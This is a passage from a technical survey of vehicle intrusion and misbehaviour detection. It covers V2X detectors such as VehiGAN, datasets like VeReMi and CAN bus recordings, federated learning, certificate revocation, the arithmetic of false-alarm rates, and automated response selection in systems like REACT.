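Here ρ is between 0.7 and 1. Senders start with a trust of 0.5 and lose it much faster than they gain it. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the average quality is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A warning from a new sender scores 0.82, and one from a sender whose trust has fallen to 0.1 scores 0.74. The sender's record makes little difference because most of the score depends on quality figures that senders supply themselves.

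### VehiGAN: learning how the fields fit together

Engineers who use fixed checks must choose a tolerance for each check and decide how to combine many weak hints. A machine-learning model can learn both from data. ETSI's specification treats machine-learning detectors as a future possibility, but researchers have already tested many.

Shahriar, who also led the work on CANShield, and a team from Virginia Tech and Qualcomm built VehiGAN from networks that train only on normal messages. They first use physics to make related fields comparable. For example, they split speed v into two components with the help of the heading θ:

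vₓ = v cos θ, and Δx ≈ vₓ Δt

The change in position along the x-axis, Δx, should match the speed component vₓ times the elapsed time. Similar relations link speed to acceleration, and heading to yaw rate (how fast the car turns). VehiGAN takes 12 such features from a sender's last ten messages, which cover about a second of driving, and arranges them in a grid.

Two networks then train against each other. The generator G turns random numbers z into fake grids, and the discriminator D gives each grid x a score for how real it looks:

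min over G, max over D: E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

The discriminator learns to score real traffic high and fakes low, while the generator learns to make fakes that score high. After training, detection uses only the discriminator, and the anomaly score is the negative of its output, −D(x). Shahriar and colleagues trained 60 versions and averaged the scores from several of the best.

The training data consisted of about a million messages from 475 vehicles in simulated Boston traffic. The test covered 35 types of false data, which a quarter of the vehicles sent continuously. Some types changed a single field, such as position, while others changed heading and yaw rate together so that the two still matched.

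The average area under the curve was about 0.89 with five or ten discriminators and 0.86 with the best single one. VehiGAN outperformed every other method compared on 20 of the 35 types, and the 2025 journal version, *VehiGAN*, reports the same result. The physics-based features also improved the simpler methods, so the adversarial training accounts for only part of the improvement.

The number of false alarms depends on the threshold, which Shahriar and colleagues recommend setting between the 99th and 99.99th percentile of normal scores. With 30 vehicles in range, a car scores 300 grids a second, so the 99th percentile would give about three false alarms a second and the 99.99th about one every 33 seconds. Unless the car merged or filtered these alarms, even the stricter setting would lead to over 100 false accusations in an hour of driving. The stricter setting would also miss more attacks.

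The team trained the networks without attacks but selected the best discriminators using a validation set that contained representative ones, so the 35 types were also not entirely new to the system. VehiGAN's average might be lower on a type of false data unlike the attacks in this set.

*Physics joins AI* (Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two approaches separate. One part of the system analyses messages with AI, the other checks whether they are physically coherent, and the system combines the results. As with the paired detectors for the CAN bus, each part may catch attacks that the other misses. But both parts examine the same message, so a well-made false message may get past both.

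### The VeReMi datasets

Most misbehaviour studies need simulated traffic, because recordings of real attacks between cars are scarce. The most widely used simulations belong to the Vehicular Reference Misbehavior (VeReMi) family, whose three versions VeReMi's *Datasets* compares:

| Version | Simulated traffic | False data | Sensor errors | Fixed training and test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeReMi (2018) | Luxembourg | 5 types, mainly false positions | No | No |
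| VeReMi Extension (2020) | Luxembourg | Also speed, timing, replay and others | Yes | No |
| VeReMi NextGen (2026) | Ingolstadt, city and motorway | 15 types, 6 of them new | Yes | Yes |

Simulated data should include sensor errors, because when positions are perfect, every small inconsistency looks like an attack. In *VeReMi NextGen*, Hermann, Remmers and colleagues (2026) take the training and test sets from different parts of the city, so a model can't score well by memorising particular streets. They also simulate cautious, normal and aggressive drivers, and cars that change pseudonyms. They found the attacks in NextGen harder to detect than those in Extension, so a high score on the older dataset may overstate how good a detector is.

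NextGen stores each attack type in its own subset. This makes it easy to withhold one type from training, although the standard split includes all 15 in both training and testing.

The simulation still has gaps. Hermann and colleagues add the false data after simulating the traffic, so other cars don't react to it. When a car falsely reports braking, for instance, the cars behind it don't slow down. NextGen also leaves out received signal strength, which the 2018 version included, so researchers can't use it to check a car's claimed position against the strength of its radio signal.

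These datasets contain far more attackers than one would expect on a road. In NextGen, 20% of vehicles are attackers. In *VeReMi_Extension*, a labelled version of the 2020 data, only about 59% of the 3.2 million messages are normal. This again inflates precision and F1.

### Detection when data is missing

Real receivers lose messages when a lorry blocks the signal or a sensor fails, but many detectors assume complete data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, Sedar and Kalalas (2026) therefore removed 1% to 20% of the values from VeReMi recordings. They removed values completely at random in some tests, and in others made the chance of losing a value depend on other values or on the value itself.

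One detector uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns which decisions earn the highest reward over time. It receives recent messages and its own earlier decisions, then labels the sender genuine or misbehaving. The reward scheme penalises a missed attack more than a false alarm. Because the reward depends on whether the label is correct, training requires labelled attacks.

The detector coped with missing data better than XGBoost, a strong method based on decision trees, on all five types of false data. Sedar and Kalalas report accuracy and F1, but these allow rough limits on recall and the false-positive rate. For a constant false position with 20% of values missing at random, accuracy was 0.82 and F1 was 0.88. Errors therefore made up 0.18 of all decisions, and the formula F1 = 2TP / (2TP + errors) gives:

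TP = 0.88 × 0.18 / (2 × 0.12) = 0.66

Correctly flagged attacks were thus about 66% of the test data, and correctly passed normal items only 16%. The remaining errors could have been missed attacks, false alarms or a mixture:

| False data | Accuracy | F1 | If every error was a missed attack | If every error was a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant position | 0.82 | 0.88 | Recall 79%, false-positive rate 0% | Recall 100%, false-positive rate 53% |
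| Random position | 0.92 | 0.86 | Recall 75%, false-positive rate 0% | Recall 100%, false-positive rate 11% |

The truth is between these extremes, probably closer to the false-alarm end because the reward penalizes missed attacks more heavily. The study is good evidence that a detector can learn to work with gaps in its data, but weaker evidence that the detector is ready for use in a car.

Some developers have begun demonstrating their systems on real vehicles. IRT SystemX's *Demonstrate the resilience of mobility services on a real vehicle* (2025) describes misbehaviour detection that the French research institute developed with Renault Ampere and other partners. Such a demonstration can show that the software works with a car's equipment, but measuring rare false alarms takes many hours of driving in ordinary traffic.

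### Federated learning

A detector should learn from many roads and drivers, but a log of V2X messages records where people went. Federated learning, which Gyftodimos and colleagues used with decision trees, leaves the logs in the cars. With neural networks, it usually repeats four steps:

1. A server sends the current model to the participating cars.
2. Each car trains the model on messages it has received.
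3. Each car returns the new model weights and keeps the messages.
4. The server averages the weights, giving more influence to cars with more data.

The shared weight is w = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ, where car k trains on nₖ of the n messages and gets a weight of wₖ. If one car trains on 1,000 messages and gets a weight of 0.2, and another trains on 3,000 and gets 0.6, the shared weight is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5.

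This can also reduce data transfer. A car that receives 300 messages a second, each of 300 bytes, collects 324 megabytes an hour. A model with 100,000 weights of four bytes each takes up 0.4 megabytes, though the car must exchange it many times during training.

Labels are a problem because no one in the car can mark messages as true or false. *Federated Learning for Misbehaviour Detection with Variational Autoencoders and Gaussian Mixture Models* (Mármol Campos, Gonzalez-Vidal and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that doesn't need them. It combines a variational autoencoder with a model that describes normal data as a mixture of bell curves, so data far from every curve looks suspicious. A cloud service merges the vehicles' models and stores misbehaviour events from all vehicles, so some information about incidents leaves the car.

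The method was tested on VeReMi, with each vehicle meant to train only on its own data. Simulations can show whether a shared model learns from divided data, but they provide little evidence about the cost of mobile traffic or the effect of cars dropping out halfway through training. A stronger test would compare the shared model with one trained on all the data in one place and with models that cars train alone, at the same false-positive rate. It would also report results for each car, because an average of city and motorway models may suit neither kind of driving. Participants can also send poisoned updates, a threat that *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) considers alongside the benefits.

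### Reporting to a misbehaviour authority

A car that detects a false message can ignore it, but other cars may still believe the sender, so the car can also report the sender to a misbehaviour authority. The authority collects reports from many vehicles and decides what to do about the sender's credentials. ETSI's specification, updated in January 2026, covers these reports in Europe. SAE International, an engineering association, sets out its own standard, J3287, in *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024).

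ETSI requires a report to include the suspicious messages and list the checks they failed, so that the authority can repeat the checks. In the 432 km/h example, the report would contain both position messages with their certificates. A report based on radar may also need the sensor readings. The reporting car signs the report with its pseudonym certificate and encrypts it.

None of this happens in real time. A car sends its reports when it has a suitable connection, such as a mobile network, the owner's Wi-Fi or the diagnostic port at a garage. Because its storage is limited, it may delete old reports. It must not send repetitive reports about the same event.

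The authority may then wait for more evidence. In *Resilient and Privacy-Preserving Threshold Vehicular Public Key Infrastructure (VPKI)* (2023), it investigates only after a set number of reports, and several authorities must confirm the misbehaviour before anyone looks up the sender's other pseudonyms. This protects honest drivers from one faulty or malicious reporter but makes the process slower.

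The right remedy depends on the cause. A car with a faulty satellite receiver, for example, needs a repair, and its owner does not deserve a penalty. *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024), a white paper from the industry association 5GAA, proposes matching remedies such as software updates and certificate control to the severity of the misbehaviour.

### Revoking certificates without exposing drivers

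If the authority decides to exclude a car, it can use a denylist or a revocation list. With a denylist, the certificate authorities stop issuing new certificates to the car. This is simple, but the car can keep using the certificates it already has. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) calculates that a car with a week's supply could keep sending accepted messages for up to seven days. With a three-year supply, a denylist would be practically useless.

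A revocation list goes to the vehicles too, so they can reject the sender's messages once they receive it. But the list can become very long. Suppose a car has 20 certificates for each week of the next three years, or 3,120 in total. At 8 bytes each, listing them takes about 25 kilobytes, so a list covering 10,000 such cars would take about 250 megabytes.

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018), which describes the American credential system, solves this with linkage values, which allow a short entry to revoke many pseudonyms. In simplified form, each week has a secret seed s, calculated from the previous week's seed with a one-way function H:

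sᵢ₊₁ = H(sᵢ)

The car's certificates for each week contain values derived from that week's seed. To revoke the car in week 40, the authority publishes s₄₀. Other cars can then calculate the seeds for later weeks and recognise the revoked certificates, but they can't run H backwards to obtain the seed for week 39.

The one-way function protects the privacy of trips the driver made before revocation. Without it, according to *Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems* (2020), revocation can link a car's expired pseudonyms, and with them every message it signed. The paper argues that even a justified revocation doesn't mean the driver deserves to lose privacy for those earlier trips.

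*Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) examines a different approach, in which the authority broadcasts an order for a trusted component in the misbehaving car to delete all the car's pseudonyms. The authority doesn't need to know the car's long-term identity, but the order has to reach the car.

Europe has been slow to settle on a revocation method. In 2020, neither ETSI's standards nor the EU's certificate policy provided for revoking vehicles' short-term certificates, according to *A Transparent Distributed Ledger-based Certificate Revocation Scheme for VANETs* (2020). ETSI's 2026 specification includes both kinds of list, but only in an example of a complete system. Whichever method Europe chooses, reporting, investigation and distribution will take far longer than the seconds in which a false braking message could cause a crash. The receiving car has to protect itself in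 the meantime, and ETSI's specification does not cover that local reaction.

Pseudonyms also make detection harder, because each change interrupts the sender's history. VehiGAN would need about a second to collect ten messages under the new pseudonym, and a trust score built up over weeks would start again at 0.5. Changing pseudonyms more often makes cars harder to follow but requires more certificates.

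The authority has a similar difficulty because ETSI requires that it be unable to link a car's short-term and long-term identities, whether the car sent the report or is the subject of it. Ten reports under ten pseudonyms could therefore come from ten cars or from one car that changed its pseudonym nine times. To find out, the authority may have to ask another part of the credential system whether the pseudonyms belong to the same car, which is the information that pseudonyms are meant to hide.

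## Whether test results hold on other vehicles and across a fleet

Researchers test V2X detectors mostly on simulated traffic. They test CAN bus detectors on recordings from real cars, but most studies use the same few sets of recordings, and most of these sets each come from a single car. A manufacturer would have to run a detector on many models for years. The detector may work less well on cars it wasn't tested on, and a false-positive rate that looks tiny in a test can produce too many alarms to handle across a fleet.

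### The recordings behind the scores

Good recordings of attacks are scarce for practical reasons. Verma, Bridges and colleagues (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to CAN IDS data*, explain that a safe test needs a closed track or a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. An attack can permanently damage an ECU, and the manufacturer may sue if the data is published. Verma's team, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, checked the public datasets against their documentation. The table combines the team's findings with those of Koltai and colleagues and of Lampe and Meng (2023), whose *can-train-and-test* presents a newer dataset.

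| Dataset | Vehicle | Attacks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIDS (2017) | Kia Soul | Flood, random frames, "impersonation" | False frames have no labels, and the documentation contradicts the data |
| Car-Hacking (2018) | Hyundai Sonata | Flood, random frames, false gear, false engine speed | Attacks recorded while parked, normal traffic while driving |
| SynCAN (2019) | None (computer-generated signals) | Fabrication, suspension, masquerade | No raw frames, and no spare normal data for measuring false positives |
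| CAN Bus Intrusion Dataset v2 (2019) | Opel Astra, Renault Clio, laboratory testbed | Fabrication, suspension, masquerade, diagnostic commands | Nearly all attacks edited into recordings afterwards |
| ROAD (2020) | One undisclosed car from the mid-2010s | Fabrication, masquerade, loss of control over acceleration | One car, and masquerades made by deleting genuine frames |
| DAGA (2022) | Volvo V40 | Flood, random frames, replay | Fabrication only |
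| CrySyS (2023) | One car | Fabrication and masquerade | Attacks on only two signals, speed and engine revolutions |
| can-train-and-test (2023) | Three Chevrolets, one Subaru | Nine kinds | No masquerade in which the genuine sender falls silent |

Car-Hacking is the most widely used of these datasets. Its normal traffic comes from about 500 seconds of driving, but Verma and colleagues decoded the signals in the attack recordings and found that nobody was driving the car. A model trained on the driving data may therefore flag everything in the attack recordings as unusual, including the genuine frames. Each attack recording also contains a silence after the last attack, 22 seconds long in one file and around 3,000 seconds in the other three, probably because the idle car went into standby. The attacks are so crude that the simple rule in Hegde and colleagues' study scores above 0.99 on them.

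The OTIDS dataset has worse problems. Its documentation says that two of the attacks begin about 250 seconds into the recording, but Verma and colleagues found false frames throughout. Labels based on the documentation would therefore count correct detections of the earlier false frames as false positives. In the "impersonation" attack, the genuine ECU keeps answering, so the attack is fabrication rather than masquerade. The guide advises against using the dataset for most purposes.

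ROAD comes closest to a realistic test. *Addressing the Lack of Comparability & Testing in CAN Intrusion Detection Research* (Verma, Iannacone and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the guide, describes how the researchers drove the car on a dynamometer during the attacks and confirmed each physical effect. To hide the car's identity, they scrambled the IDs and payloads, removed diagnostic messages, and replaced certain constant, irregular or very rare messages with filler. Irregular messages are hard for a timing model, so ROAD may be somewhat easier than the original traffic.

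The CrySyS recordings cover city streets, country roads and motorways. They were made by Koltai and colleagues' laboratory, which had earlier released a tool for writing attacks into normal recordings. Edited recordings are safe and cheap to produce, but they don't show whether the attack would have affected the car. SynCAN has the same limitation, although it contains some of the subtlest masquerade attacks available.

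### Five methods on seven datasets

In June 2026, Koltai and colleagues published a comparison of five detection methods on seven of these datasets, all except can-train-and-test. One method learns normal sequences of IDs, another draws a one-class boundary, and a third learns association rules about which vehicle states occur together. They tested these three on attacks that add frames. They tested the other two, CANet and CANShield, on attacks that alter signals, because both methods analyze signals.

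The study trained each method only on normal traffic, mostly with default settings, and apparently trained a new model for each dataset. It therefore tests whether a method works on another car after retraining, which is easier than using an already trained model on a different car. The scores are also higher than a manufacturer should expect, because the study set thresholds to the values that gave the best F1.

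The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) as a percentage:

| Dataset | ID sequences | One-class boundary | Association rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIDS | 0.00 | 77.59 | 0.00 |
| Opel Astra | 19.18 | 80.80 | 0.24 |
| Renault Clio | 22.02 | 85.34 | 88.43 |
| Laboratory testbed | 26.30 | 80.64 | 45.27 |
| Car-Hacking | 46.94 | 96.28 | 97.90 |
| CrySyS | 89.08 | 94.43 | 96.69 |
| DAGA | 99.58 | 10.05 | 56.24 |
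| ROAD | 11.61 | 93.28 | 26.96 |

Every method did well on the data its inventors had used. The method based on ID sequences comes from the same paper as DAGA, where its balanced accuracy was 99.81%. On OTIDS it fell to 50%. The poor labels in OTIDS may explain part of this drop, but the one-class boundary reached 89% on the same dataset.

The one-class boundary failed on DAGA instead, despite an F1 of 97.82%. A program that flagged everything would get the same F1 if about 96% of the scored items were attacks. That share is plausible because Koltai and colleagues scored many results in one-second windows, and DAGA has no attack-free windows if they are any longer.

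The Opel Astra and the Renault Clio give the clearest comparison. Their recordings contain identical attacks, so differences in results probably come from the cars' normal traffic. The association rules had an F1 of 30% on the Astra and 89% on the Clio. The one-class boundary varied much less, with 79% on the Astra and 85% on the Clio. Some methods may depend on the vehicle far more than others, but two cars are too few to establish which.

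The signal-based methods declined sharply on real cars:

| Dataset | CANet, MCC | CANShield, MCC |
|---|---|---|
| SynCAN (synthetic) | 85.92% | 83.68% |
| ROAD (real car) | 17.18% | 50.15% |
| CrySyS (real car) | 26.96% | 11.78% |

Koltai and colleagues suspect that SynCAN is too simple because it has only a few signals, which behave alike. CANet's shared vector may work poorly when signals differ as much as they do in a real car. Changing the settings didn't solve the problem, and CANet never detected more than 17% of the attacks in twelve attempts on CrySyS.

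Those attempts also give a rough idea of how much the choice of threshold inflates the main results. With thresholds at fixed percentiles, CANet's F1 on CrySyS was between 1.3% and 6.4%, compared with 30.83% at the best-F1 threshold. Other differences between the runs may explain some of the gap.

Results also varied with the type of attack. Averaged across datasets, the best of the three frame-based methods reached an F1 of 94.2% on floods, 50.7% on replayed messages and 13.5% on suspension attacks. A manufacturer would therefore learn little from a detector's result on floods about its recall on the other two.

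Koltai and colleagues also considered including SAIDuCANT, the widely cited detector with the apparently swapped counts, which Olufowobi and colleagues published in 2020. They noticed the error only because they rebuilt the method and compared its counts with the known share of attacks in the data. They left the method out of their comparison because the corrected scores were substantially different.

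### When both the car and the attack are new

The comparison by Koltai and colleagues doesn't show how well a trained model works on a car that wasn't in its training data. Lampe and Meng designed the can-train-and-test dataset to measure this. They recorded four cars with six drivers and carried out many of the attacks on rural roads. The dataset has separate tests for familiar and unfamiliar cars, each with familiar and unfamiliar attacks.

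Averaged over Lampe and Meng's models, F1 was 0.498 when both the car and the attacks were familiar, 0.458 when only the attacks were new, and 0.421 when only the car was new. They infer that a new car may disrupt a detector more than a new attack does. However, these averages mix two ways of calculating F1, since some models' published scores cover only attacks while others also include success on normal traffic, weighted by how common that traffic is.

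The second calculation can make a useless detector look excellent. A clustering method called BIRCH had the best F1 in both tests with an unfamiliar car, including 0.962 on familiar attacks. In that test, 97.45% of the frames were normal. A program that never raised an alarm would have a weighted F1 of:

0.9745 × (2 × 0.9745) / (1 + 0.9745) = 0.962

BIRCH's accuracy, precision and recall also match those of the silent program to four decimal places, so it probably flagged nothing.

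The models with attack-only scores are more informative. These are F1 scores from one of the dataset's four parts:

| Model | Familiar car and attacks | New car only | New attacks only | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra trees | 0.444 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.325 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.017 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.314 | 0.043 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

All three models were mediocre on familiar data and close to useless on anything new. Their results don't show whether a new car or a new attack lowers performance more. The models learned from labelled attacks, so the results may not apply to models of normal traffic.

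Network traffic can differ even between models of the same brand. The 2011 Chevrolet Impala and the 2016 Chevrolet Silverado share only some IDs, and the Silverado often sends longer payloads under those IDs. A manufacturer would probably need to train or at least calibrate a detector for each model.

Another option is to train the detector in each car. Blevins and colleagues put their counting method on a small computer that plugs into the diagnostic port, records the car's traffic, learns the normal gap for each ID and shows alerts with small lights. The training recording must be free of attacks, and they recommend that the driver use as many of the car's functions as possible to capture more IDs. They caution that the best threshold from their test car may not suit other vehicles.

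### Updates, repairs and new driving conditions

A detector trained on the right car can still become outdated. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, distinguish data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and correct labels changes. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) expresses the distinction with a formula:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

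Here x is the measured traffic and y is its label, "normal" or "attack". If a driver moves from a flat city to the mountains, P(x) changes because the traffic now includes more long descents, which were always normal but rare in the training data. If a software update changes the interval of a message from 10 to 12.5 milliseconds, P(y | x) also changes, because a gap that used to be suspicious is now normal.

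Even one such change can cause constant alarms. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5 milliseconds, as in the earlier example, the new gap is (12.5 − 10) / 0.5 = 5 standard deviations above the old mean. A detector with a threshold of four would flag this message 80 times a second, in every updated car, until someone retrained it.

Research on ordinary computer networks suggests that such problems are common. According to *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, even subtle changes in normal traffic often sharply increase false positives. *An incremental hybrid adaptive network-based IDS in Software Defined Networks* (2024) lists updated or replaced devices and changes in user behaviour among the causes. In a car, the equivalents would be a software update, a repair that installs a different ECU, or a new driver.

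Lampe and Meng describe a far more common change, which occurs when a driver uses a car's electrical accessories with the engine off. Many ECUs then sleep or send nothing. A detector trained only on driving would probably treat the missing messages as a long series of attacks, so Lampe and Meng recorded both conditions.

Some methods detect drift by watching for a sudden change in the detector's error rate, but this requires correct labels, which nobody in a car can supply. Others compare the distribution of recent traffic with that of older traffic. These need no labels, but an attack also changes the traffic, so a difference doesn't prove that retraining is safe. A manufacturer can retrain the detector on test cars before it releases an update, but it may not know about a repair at an independent garage.

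Detectors that recognise an ECU by its voltage face the same difficulty, because voltages change over time. *On the Robustness of Signal Characteristic-Based Sender Identification* (2019) describes updating the model with frames from normal operation, which works for gradual changes. After an abrupt change, it is hard to tell which frames are trustworthy, and malicious frames could end up in the update. The paper suggests using message authentication codes to obtain frames of known origin, despite the overhead they add on a CAN bus.

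### From a false-positive rate to alarms per hour

Published measurements support the earlier figure of about 2,000 frames a second on a busy CAN bus. The recordings Blevins and colleagues used to test their methods contain 1,588,263 frames in about 12.3 minutes, or 2,150 a second, and about 2,070 a second without the false frames. Koltai and colleagues report about 1,600 frames a second.

At 2,000 frames a second, the bus carries 7.2 million frames in an hour of driving, so even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would give 7,200 false alarms an hour in each car.

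The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common attacks are. If r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and π the share of frames that are malicious, then:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose one frame in a million is malicious, recall is 99%, and the false-positive rate f is 0.1%. Precision is then 0.00000099 / (0.00000099 + 0.001), or about 0.00099, so roughly one alarm in a thousand is real. In an hour with 7.2 million frames, the detector would flag about 7 malicious frames and 7,200 normal ones. Perfect recall would hardly improve precision, because nearly all the alarms come from normal traffic.

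Ignoring the rarity of attacks when judging a detector is called the base-rate fallacy. Goldschmidt and Chudá give a milder example from general network security, with one attack for every 100 normal items. At that ratio, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones.

A rate of one malicious frame in a million is far too pessimistic for a fleet, since it would mean seven malicious frames an hour in the average car. Suppose instead that a million cars each drive for one hour in a day, and an attacker sends 1,000 malicious frames to one of them. The cars' data buses carry 7.2 trillion frames that day. The detector flags 990 of the malicious frames and 7.2 billion normal ones, so about one alarm in 7 million is real.

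The number of false alarms falls in proportion to the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate per frame | False alarms in one car | False alarms in the fleet per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7,200 an hour | 7.2 billion |
| 1 in a million | 7.2 an hour | 7.2 million |
| 1 in a billion | One every 139 hours | 7,200 |

Häckel and colleagues thought that customers would not accept even one false warning a month. If each false positive causes a warning, the false positive rate for someone who drives 30 hours a month must be below about 5 per billion frames.

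### Grouping frames into incidents

A practical system would not warn the driver about every flagged frame. It could report an incident only when the detector flags at least ten frames within the same second. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector wrongly flags two frames a second on average. If these errors were independent, their number would follow a Poisson distribution, and the chance of ten or more in one second would be:

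P(10 or more) = 1 − Σ e⁻² 2ᵏ / k!, for k from 0 to 9, ≈ 0.000046

This is about one second in 21,500, so the 7,200 false alarms an hour would fall to one false incident every six hours. An attack that added 100 frames a second would still easily exceed the limit. The rule would miss an attack that added only a few frames a second, so grouping also lowers recall somewhat.

Many real errors share a cause, so they are not independent. An emergency stop on ice produces unusual traffic for several seconds, and a failing sensor may do so for weeks. Suppose the same 7,200 false alarms all fall within 36 seconds of each hour, at 200 a second. Then all 36 seconds exceed the limit, over 200 times as many as before. If those seconds form three continuous bursts and the software merges each burst into one incident, the driver gets three false incidents an hour.

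The same false-positive rate per frame can mean three false incidents an hour or one every six hours. Researchers can find out which only by running the detector on long, continuous recordings and counting the false incidents.

Even the lower figure is too high for a fleet. With one false incident every six hours of driving, the million cars would report about 167,000 a day, or five million a month. At the earlier estimate of ten minutes per alert, a manufacturer would need about 5,000 analysts to review them all.

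Errors are also related across cars. A software update could set off the same false alarm in every car of one model on the same morning. The manufacturer could match the alarms to its update schedule and dismiss them together, but only after ruling out an attack on the whole fleet. Similarly, if a detector can't identify a certain masquerade attack in one car, it will probably miss it in every car with the same software and hardware, so a larger fleet doesn't necessarily improve the chance of detection.

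### Measured alarm rates and the length of tests

Measured rates differ enormously, partly because the detectors count different things:

| Detector | Conditions | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hegde and colleagues, isolation forest | ROAD, car on a dynamometer | 144,000 to 360,000 |
| Blevins and colleagues, counting method | ROAD, car on a dynamometer | About 4,200 |
| Häckel and colleagues, one of two detectors | Prototype car, eight hours of normal operation | 0.9 |

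The figures for Hegde and colleagues are calculated from their typical false-positive rate of 2% to 5%, with 2,000 frames a second and a new window for every frame. They call this rate the main remaining bottleneck and say that a stricter threshold would reduce it. Blevins and colleagues report 1,821 alerts a minute, but they multiplied the share of false alarms by the number of all frames instead of only the flagged ones. The table uses the earlier estimate of about 70 a minute. Both detectors would raise fewer alarms if the software grouped the frames.

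Häckel and colleagues' result is the most relevant to ordinary driving because it comes from a working car without attacks. However, seven false alarms are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. The detector also assessed time intervals on a different kind of network, so its rate doesn't show what a CAN detector would achieve.

Most public datasets are too short to demonstrate an acceptable rate. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a detector that raises no false alarms in T hours could still have a true rate of up to about 3/T per hour. Even if researchers kept all of a dataset's normal traffic for testing, a perfect result would leave these rates possible:

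| Dataset | Attack-free traffic | Highest plausible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Car-Hacking | About 500 seconds | 22 an hour |
| CrySyS | Just over 2.5 hours | 1.2 an hour |
| ROAD | About 3 hours | 1 an hour |
| can-train-and-test | About 92 million frames, or 13 hours at 2,000 a second | One every 4 hours |

To show that a driver would get less than one false alarm in a month of 30 driving hours, a manufacturer needs at least 90 driving hours without a false alarm. These hours should come from many cars, drivers and seasons, because false alarms cluster. A manufacturer could collect them by running the detector in customers' cars without letting it warn drivers or block messages. A thousand cars driving an hour a day would provide 30,000 hours in a month. If there were no false alarms in that time, the true rate would probably be below one per 10,000 hours.

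Silent running would not measure recall, because hardly any of those cars would be under attack. To measure it, the manufacturer would still have to stage attacks on each model, preferably after every major software update.

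## How a vehicle chooses a response without waiting for a person

The false-alarm rate a manufacturer can accept depends on how the car responds, because a false alarm that is only logged does little harm, but one that makes the car brake hard on a motorway could kill someone. An intrusion response system has to choose a response within seconds or less, with no time to consult the VSOC and usually without certainty that an attack is happening.

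### From a log entry to safe mode

The table lists the main responses, roughly from mild to drastic:

| Response | What the car does | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Records the event | Storage |
| Notify | Tells the VSOC, other ECUs or the driver | An analyst's time or a distracted driver |
| Demand authentication | Makes a sender prove its identity again | Delay, or silence from an ECU that can't do it |
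| Drop frames | Discards suspicious messages | Loss of genuine data |
| Limit or isolate a unit | Restricts or cuts an ECU's communication | Loss of some or all of its functions |
| Restart a unit | Reboots an ECU or one of its programs | A function missing for the duration |
| Enter safe mode | Keeps only what the car needs to drive or stop safely | Reduced performance or a stopped car |

The order depends on the component. Restarting the radio is much milder than dropping frames that carry brake commands.

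Dropping false frames is also difficult because every ECU on a CAN bus receives every frame directly. A gateway can only block frames on their way to another bus, so each receiving ECU on the same bus would have to discard them itself. If the false frames carry the same ID as genuine ones, discarding every frame with that ID also discards the genuine ones, so the response to a fabrication attack has the same effect as a suspension attack.

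Hamad, Tsantekidis and Prevelakis warn in *Red-Zone* (2019) that restarting a component, a common response in ordinary computing, can cause an accident if the car needs that component at the time. The attacker may also exploit the same flaw again as soon as the program is running. The paper proposes an intermediate state, the "red zone", for software that behaves oddly but hasn't crossed a final limit. While a program is in this state, the car restricts and traces its communication, and other components trust its data less. The car stops the program only if it crosses the limit.

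For example, if the satellite positioning software behaves suspiciously, the map display can keep showing the position with a warning sign, while the self-driving functions switch to inertial sensors. A wider red zone gives the car more time to prepare but causes more false alarms.

### Why the effect is more useful than the attack's name

The simplest response system is a list that assigns a countermeasure to each known attack. An unknown attack has no entry, so the system either has no countermeasure to apply or, if a classifier mistakes it for a known attack, applies the wrong one.

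REACT, the response system that Hamad and colleagues published in 2024, starts from what the attack does to the car. It distinguishes five effects:

| Effect | Example | Some possible responses |
|---|---|---|
| Altered information | A camera misclassifies a manipulated object | Use another data source, re-initialise |
| Altered timing | Messages on a bus arrive late | Correct the timing, redirect traffic |
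| Disclosure of information | The infotainment system leaks data | Tighten access control, change firewall rules |
| Unavailable system | A flood cuts off a component | Limit the attacker's resources, enter safe mode |
| Altered behaviour | A tampered component sends wrong commands | Restart it, enter safe mode |

Another 14 general responses, ranging from isolation to no action, suit any effect. If two floods that use different message IDs cut off the same sensor, the car needs another source for that sensor's data in both cases, even if only one flood resembles an attack in the training data. REACT's model also includes links from one effect to another, such as when an attacker uses information leaked from the infotainment system to reach the engine.

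REACT needs the attack's source, target and effect, so it requires more information from the detector than a list of attack names would. A detector such as CANShield may show that a speed reading is false without identifying which ECU to isolate.

### How REACT scores its options

REACT first estimates the attack's impact. It adapts HEAVENS, a method that engineers use to assess risks while designing a car, and adds a term for the current situation:

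I = w_S S + w_F F + w_O O + w_P P + w_E E

S, F, O and P are the safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts, each scored 0 (none), 1 (low), 10 (medium) or 100 (high). E describes the environment, which in the prototype means only speed. It is 0 below 30 km/h, 1 from 30, 10 from 50 and 100 from 75. The weights w determine how much each term counts.

Each response has a cost, which depends on how much it reduces availability (A) and performance (Perf). It also has a benefit, which uses the same four categories as the impact but has its own values:

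c = w_A A + w_Perf Perf

b = w_S S + w_F F + w_O O + w_P P

Security experts set the initial values. Hamad and colleagues then tested two ways of choosing. Simple additive weighting combines cost and benefit into one preference score, which in its basic form is:

p = w_c × (lowest cost / cost) + w_b × (benefit / highest benefit)

The alternative, linear programming, selects the single response with either the highest benefit or the lowest cost among those that cost less than the attack's impact.

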